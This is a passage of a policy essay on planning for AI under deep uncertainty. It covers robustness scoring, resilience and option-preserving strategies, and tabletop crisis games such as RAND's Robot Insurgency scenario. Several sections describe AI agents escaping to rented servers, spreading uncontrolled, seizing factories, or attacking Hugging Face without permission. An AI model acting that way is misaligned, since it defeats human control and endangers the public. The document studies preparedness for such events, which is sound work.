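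The crisis pilot is skewed in a similar direction because the team preferred severe scenarios. The team found that each of its scenarios could occur in at least two of the British government's five, and concluded that a government could not dismiss the capabilities as outside the range of uncertainty it had declared. But only 14% of the crisis scenarios fitted Slow Burn, so a minister who expects slow progress could accept the whole analysis and still think most of the spending unnecessary.

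Mogensen and Thorstad raise a deeper version of this worry: any measure of robustness seems to contain the probabilities that deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out. If a capability passes a test in 9 of 28 scenarios, its score is its chance of passing when all 28 are equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad think the worry may be answerable. In practice, planners can reduce it by varying the weights on the scenarios and reporting where the choice changes, as Robalino and Lempert did. Ministers then need to agree only on whether the chance of take-off is between 5% and 42%, which is much easier than agreeing on an exact number. This method doesn't account for scenarios that nobody included.

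### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position from a sceptical view of AI risk. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will spread slowly and stay under human control, as earlier general technologies did. They accept that this won't persuade experts who fear uncontrollable superintelligence. Like other critics, they think probabilities for AI risk have no solid basis. The effects of each policy are also uncertain, and sometimes it is unclear even whether a policy would help or harm. They add that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people reject.

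They therefore want policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Their main recommendation is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so as to limit the damage when it does. They sort resilience policies into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- strengthening knowledge and institutions, for example with research on AI risks and more technical expertise in government
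- direct defences that help in any future, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI widely, through competition, open models and several competing regulators

They call the first three groups "no regret" and hope that people on both sides can support them. The fourth group would help if AI is a normal technology, but it could make a superintelligence harder to control.

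Narayanan and Kapoor developed the argument in a second essay for the institute in May 2026, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* When internet worms began to cause billions of dollars of damage, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and repaired it faster, while governments left access to computers unrestricted. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the change was painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today. For biological threats, they suggest screening orders for synthetic biology and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. By contrast, restricting access to the best models gains a few months at most, because open models are only months behind.

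Governments have nonetheless invested little in resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect this is because resilience requires money, laws and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. These requirements also make their proposal less robust than it appears, because it would work in every future only if governments became good at things they have long done badly.

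The July attack on Hugging Face offers some support to both sides. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, which is an example of resilience, but a small hospital would probably have fared worse. Limits on public access to AI models would not have stopped the attack, because an unreleased model did most of the damage.

The fourth group doesn't meet Narayanan and Kapoor's own standard. They reject nonproliferation (limiting who can obtain powerful AI) partly because it would concentrate the market and leave single points of failure if AI is normal. They acknowledge that promoting open models carries the opposite danger if AI isn't normal. Each policy helps in one future and harms in the other, so choosing between them takes a judgement about which future is more likely. They recommend pursuing the fourth group cautiously and being ready to change course. If the ability to change course matters,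 it counts against open models, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, whereas a government can repeal a licensing law.

### Bland lists and costly bets

Policies that add expertise or improve coordination score well in every scenario partly because few people object to them. They may also be too general to stop any particular threat. For example, Britain's general emergency capabilities could not replace the testing and contact tracing that COVID-19 required.

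The storytelling test in AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* is one way to check a bland policy, such as hiring experts into government. If a model escaped to rented servers, the experts might recognise the danger within an hour but still be unable to get the servers cut off. The government would also need the legal power to do that, which a list of generally useful policies might not include.

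A search for robust options also tends to leave out expensive actions that matter enormously in one future. CFG says its list may omit policies specific to one scenario. In the crisis pilot, four of the 13 capabilities, all for containing AI systems and what they run on, were in demand only in scenarios that threatened human existence. Ranking capabilities by how many scenarios call for them will place such capabilities low, even if nothing else would work in those futures.

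The state laboratory in the invented example is a bet of this kind. If the chance of continued progress is 30%, the laboratory has the highest average when the chance of take-off is above about 26%, and building capacity does better below that. A government therefore needs some view of the chance of take-off to decide whether to leave the laboratory out.

It could, however, fund the slow parts of the bet and postpone the rest. Suppose it builds capacity and also chooses a site, draws up plans and trains a core staff for the laboratory, and that this option scores 6, 6 and 12. Compared with building capacity alone, that is one point lower in the slow and continued futures and twelve points higher in a take-off. This option's largest regret is 8, the lowest of any on the list, and it has the highest average score if the probability of a take-off is between about 8% and 43%.

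*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock) recommends a strategy of this sort for AI regulation, in which governments avoid heavy rules now but start preparing to regulate well later, because institutions take a long time to build. Its proposals include reporting requirements for AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and the capacity to test models before release. RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly advises the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes, and on keeping its options open. It does not present this as a way to win the AI race or slow it down.

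Winter and Bullock say that their measures would place only negligible burdens on companies. That is plausible for whistleblower protection but less so for mandatory testing before release, which could delay a product. They also argue that if AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, almost anything a government can do to improve the odds even slightly is worth the cost. This argument has the same weakness as the cost-loss rule. Because it relies on the size of the stakes, it would justify nearly any measure, whether or not it is on their list. A finance minister who can fund only three measures would still have to compare what each one adds.

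## Rehearsing AI crises in games and exercises

A scenario game, or tabletop exercise, presents a group of players with an invented crisis. They take roles, often as ministers or company heads, and have a few hours to decide what to do. One way to find out what a measure would add is to leave it out of the game and see what the players try to use.

In a written scenario, the writer decides what everybody does. For example, an AI model might copy itself to rented servers while three government departments each wait for another to act. In a game, three people play those departments, and the facilitator can see whether they wait. A player who wants to cut off the servers has to name the law that allows it, and a colleague who knows the law can object. The facilitator can also measure how long the group takes to agree on who is in charge.

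In some games, events follow a script, and the players' responses don't change what happens next. In others, teams with conflicting aims act against one another, and dice or a referee decide the results. A scripted game can show that players lack a power or plan they need. Testing a strategy requires a game with opposing teams, because a strategy can fail when an opponent reacts to it.

### One game from start to finish

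RAND's Infinite Potential series is a set of scripted games about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and crises on the way to it. AGI is roughly AI that could match people at every intellectual task. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe one game step by step in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. They think American policy on AGI will develop mostly in response to crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain to legislate for in advance. They therefore want officials to practise responding.

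Ten to sixteen people, with no preparation, spend two hours playing the senior officials of the National Security Council, who advise the president. The facilitator plays the national security adviser. Each player speaks for a department but doesn't have to imitate the person who runs it. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like the present.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and reports of similar attacks are arriving from other countries. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players can question the expert, and then must recommend a response to the president.

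The second turn is set a week later. The attackers turn out to be uncontrolled AI agents that do not communicate. They have spread through computer systems worldwide and started to take over factories. The players advise the president again.

In the debrief, the facilitator asks the players to judge their first advice in light of what they learned later. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it. Throughout the game, notetakers record the issues the players argue about, the capabilities they want and the response plans, or playbooks, they wish existed. RAND analysts who watched the games then compare the notes from several runs.

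In all four runs, players argued in the first turn mainly about who had attacked. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agents spread. The United States could hardly do both at once. A list of desirable capabilities could include both military deterrence and cooperation with China without showing that using one could rule out the other, so this is the game's most useful result. The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications.

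Every group wanted to switch off only the most dangerous machines, but players doubted that the government could do this. It would need help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would use to coordinate the response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and could not agree on whether to encourage citizens to destroy dangerous machines themselves.

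### What players found missing

By autumn 2025, RAND's team had run 52 games using nine scenarios, according to Girven, who works on the series. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. Published reports cover only some of them.

Two other American reports allow a comparison. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers a race with China, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a pandemic, which 119 players worked through over ten games. In Europe, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on games in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed these games with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute.

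| Scenario | Runs | First turn, then second turn | What players argued about | What they found missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China launches a $200 billion programme to reach AGI in a year; an American company then says it has got there and asks for government support | Whether the technical claims are true, and whether being first brings a lasting advantage | Government ability to judge AI progress at home and abroad; a framework for working with AI companies |
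| Robot Insurgency | 4 | An unexplained cyberattack; uncontrolled AI agents turn out to be responsible | Who did it, and what they will attack next | Fast attribution, selective shutdown, backup systems, a response plan |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and groups race to get such weapons | Whether to restrict AI models or pursue particular attackers | Biological surveillance and early warning; monitoring of who is acquiring such weapons |
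| FlowGPT, the European game | 3 | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks; an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards then appears | When the attacks become a national crisis, and whether to act against a company the state has funded | Agreed escalation thresholds, independent testing, a review of which systems are exposed |

RAND has also pooled 17 games that took place in Europe or used European scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026. It identifies the issues players raised and the capabilities and playbooks they thought Europe would need before and during a crisis. Pooling the games helps to distinguish needs that recur across scenarios from those specific to one. What players asked for may still differ from what would have worked.

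In most of these reports, the players need to judge an AI system but cannot do so themselves, so they have to trust the company that built it, whether the scenario involves a race, a cyberattack or a criminal gang. In the FlowGPT game, that company had a motive to play down the danger. Evidence from outside the games supports this finding, since even METR needed Anthropic's permission to study its unreleased models.

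The European players also lacked decision triggers. Nobody had agreed in advance when a wave of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis, so the players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They wanted thresholds set beforehand. The game shows that having no thresholds can delay a response, but it does not show that such thresholds would hold up any better than Anthropic's did.

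Some differences between the games come from their settings. The Americans worried about how China would exploit the crisis, while the Europeans worried about punishing a company their own government had promoted, and about whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies. In Two Moonshots, the players' advice also reflected their existing beliefs. Those who thought falling behind China was the greater threat wanted to speed up American AI or hinder China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. The game exposed this disagreement but, on this evidence, did little to resolve it.

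### Races with cards and dice

Intelligence Rising is an earlier game, played with cards and dice, in which a race develops among the players. Academics began work on it in 2018. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games over four years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), the pattern that stood out was runaway competition that pushes players to adopt unsafe technology.

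This is weak evidence for the causal link from rival strength to haste, which otherwise rests mostly on theory. The designers intended the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so they had reason to build a world where racing is tempting and dangerous. Although 43 games were played, the findings are the recollections of three senior facilitators who knew the game's purpose and were questioned by an expert in eliciting judgements. RAND's notetakers, by contrast, recorded events as they happened.

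The AI Futures Project uses games to write scenarios as well as to rehearse them. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, according to the reading notes *AI 2027 — A Teaching Walkthrough*. In the group's exercise, which can last six hours or more, players take the parts of governments, AI companies and others, and one person plays the AI systems. That player draws the AIs' goals from a set of possibilities, some of which the developers never intended, so the other players can't assume the AIs are on their side.

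A game's starting assumptions strongly affect its outcome. In one session, the American government was unusually competent and alarmed about AI. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, the Chinese government was competent and alarmed, everybody else behaved as expected, and the AIs won easily. One session of each proves little, but a minister who had played only the first might become far too confident about a pause. A referee's on-the-spot ruling on whether a secret project stays secret can change the result just as much.

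### What a game is evidence of

A game's findings often follow from its premise. Smith and colleagues' players concluded that it might be nearly impossible to respond to the rogue agents, but in the script, those agents had already spread around the world before the second turn. Likewise, players who don't know who attacked them will ask for better attribution, and players facing a pandemic will ask for disease surveillance. A useful check is whether the designers could have predicted the finding before anybody played. They could probably have predicted the demand for attribution. The warning about compromised networks is more informative, because three of the four groups missed it.

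Most players are not the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis. Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. Nine of the twelve players in the third run were junior analysts, while all eleven in the fourth came from government. Some of the main demands were the same in both runs, perhaps because the needs are obvious or because the script led players to them.

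Other games have involved people closer to the real decision-makers. Each European session had 15 to 20 senior officials playing Cabinet members. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a cyber strategy exercise held there on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Members of two committees of the House of Representatives took part. But even a real minister faces no real consequences for shutting down a power grid in a game, so players may be bolder than they would be in office. A two-hour session also leaves out the lobbying, legal advice and lack of sleep that officials would face in a crisis.

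Repeating the exercise also provides limited evidence. If half of all groups would raise an issue, all four would do so about 1 time in 16, so agreement among all four is weaker evidence than it sounds. Smith and colleagues also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs, and the groups were not a random sample of any population.

A vivid exercise can also distort participants' sense of risk. After an afternoon fighting rogue AI agents, they may think such agents more likely, even though a designer chose the scenario and playing it gave no evidence of its likelihood. In the worst case, a ministry rehearses one crisis so thoroughly that it neglects others, as Britain did before Covid-19 when its pandemic planning focused on influenza.

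The usual reply is that games are meant to find gaps, not to estimate probabilities. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". This answers much of the criticism, because a gap can be confirmed outside the game. If players say that no official has the power to disconnect a data centre, a lawyer can check, so the players' seniority doesn't matter. Repeating a game also helps more with finding gaps than with estimating probabilities. A problem that one group in four would notice has a 68% chance of turning up at least once in four games, and 94% in ten.

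Shenk and colleagues report that their players ranked biological surveillance first among the capabilities they needed. That may be correct, but the right ranking depends on how likely the crisis is, what each capability costs and how well it would work, and a game measures none of these. A treasury should treat such a list as candidates for the kind of comparison attempted by CFG and by Mengesha and colleagues.

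### Did the rehearsal help?

The attack on Hugging Face partly tests the realism of the Robot Insurgency script, which RAND published nine months earlier. In both, an attack of unknown origin turned out within about ten days to be the work of AI agents acting without permission. The designers had chosen a realistic problem, although the real attack killed nobody. But OpenAI traced the agents through its own security alert, so the case is no evidence of whether any government had become better at attribution.

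The players had also asked for a back channel to China about rogue AI in spring 2025, and the two governments agreed on an alert channel in September 2026. The attack and the trade talks are more immediate causes of the agreement. A planning paper that cited the game, or a former player who had drafted the proposal, would be evidence that the game contributed.

Smith and colleagues propose a better test within the series, in which players repeat a scenario with a capability they lacked the first time, such as rapid attribution. If they still can't agree on a response, attribution was not the main obstacle. The designers would decide how well the new capability works, so a good result would show only that it is worth having if it works as they imagine.

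A government would need a comparison group to find out whether playing a crisis game improves later decisions. A ministry could randomly assign half its crisis teams to play a game while the others spent the same two hours reading the scenario. Six months later, all the teams would face a surprise drill about a different crisis, since repeating the first one would mostly test memory. Graders who didn't know which teams had played would time how long each took to name a lead department and find the legal power it needed. If the players were no faster, the ministry could save its officials' time by handing out the written scenario instead.

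Organisers could track whether the gaps that players found are later closed, which would be cheaper than running an experiment. After each game, they could publish the gaps, with a named official and a deadline for each, and check a year later which had been closed. Any gap still open would show that the game had not led to a fix. If a gap had been closed, the organisers would still need to find out whether the official had been going to fix it anyway.
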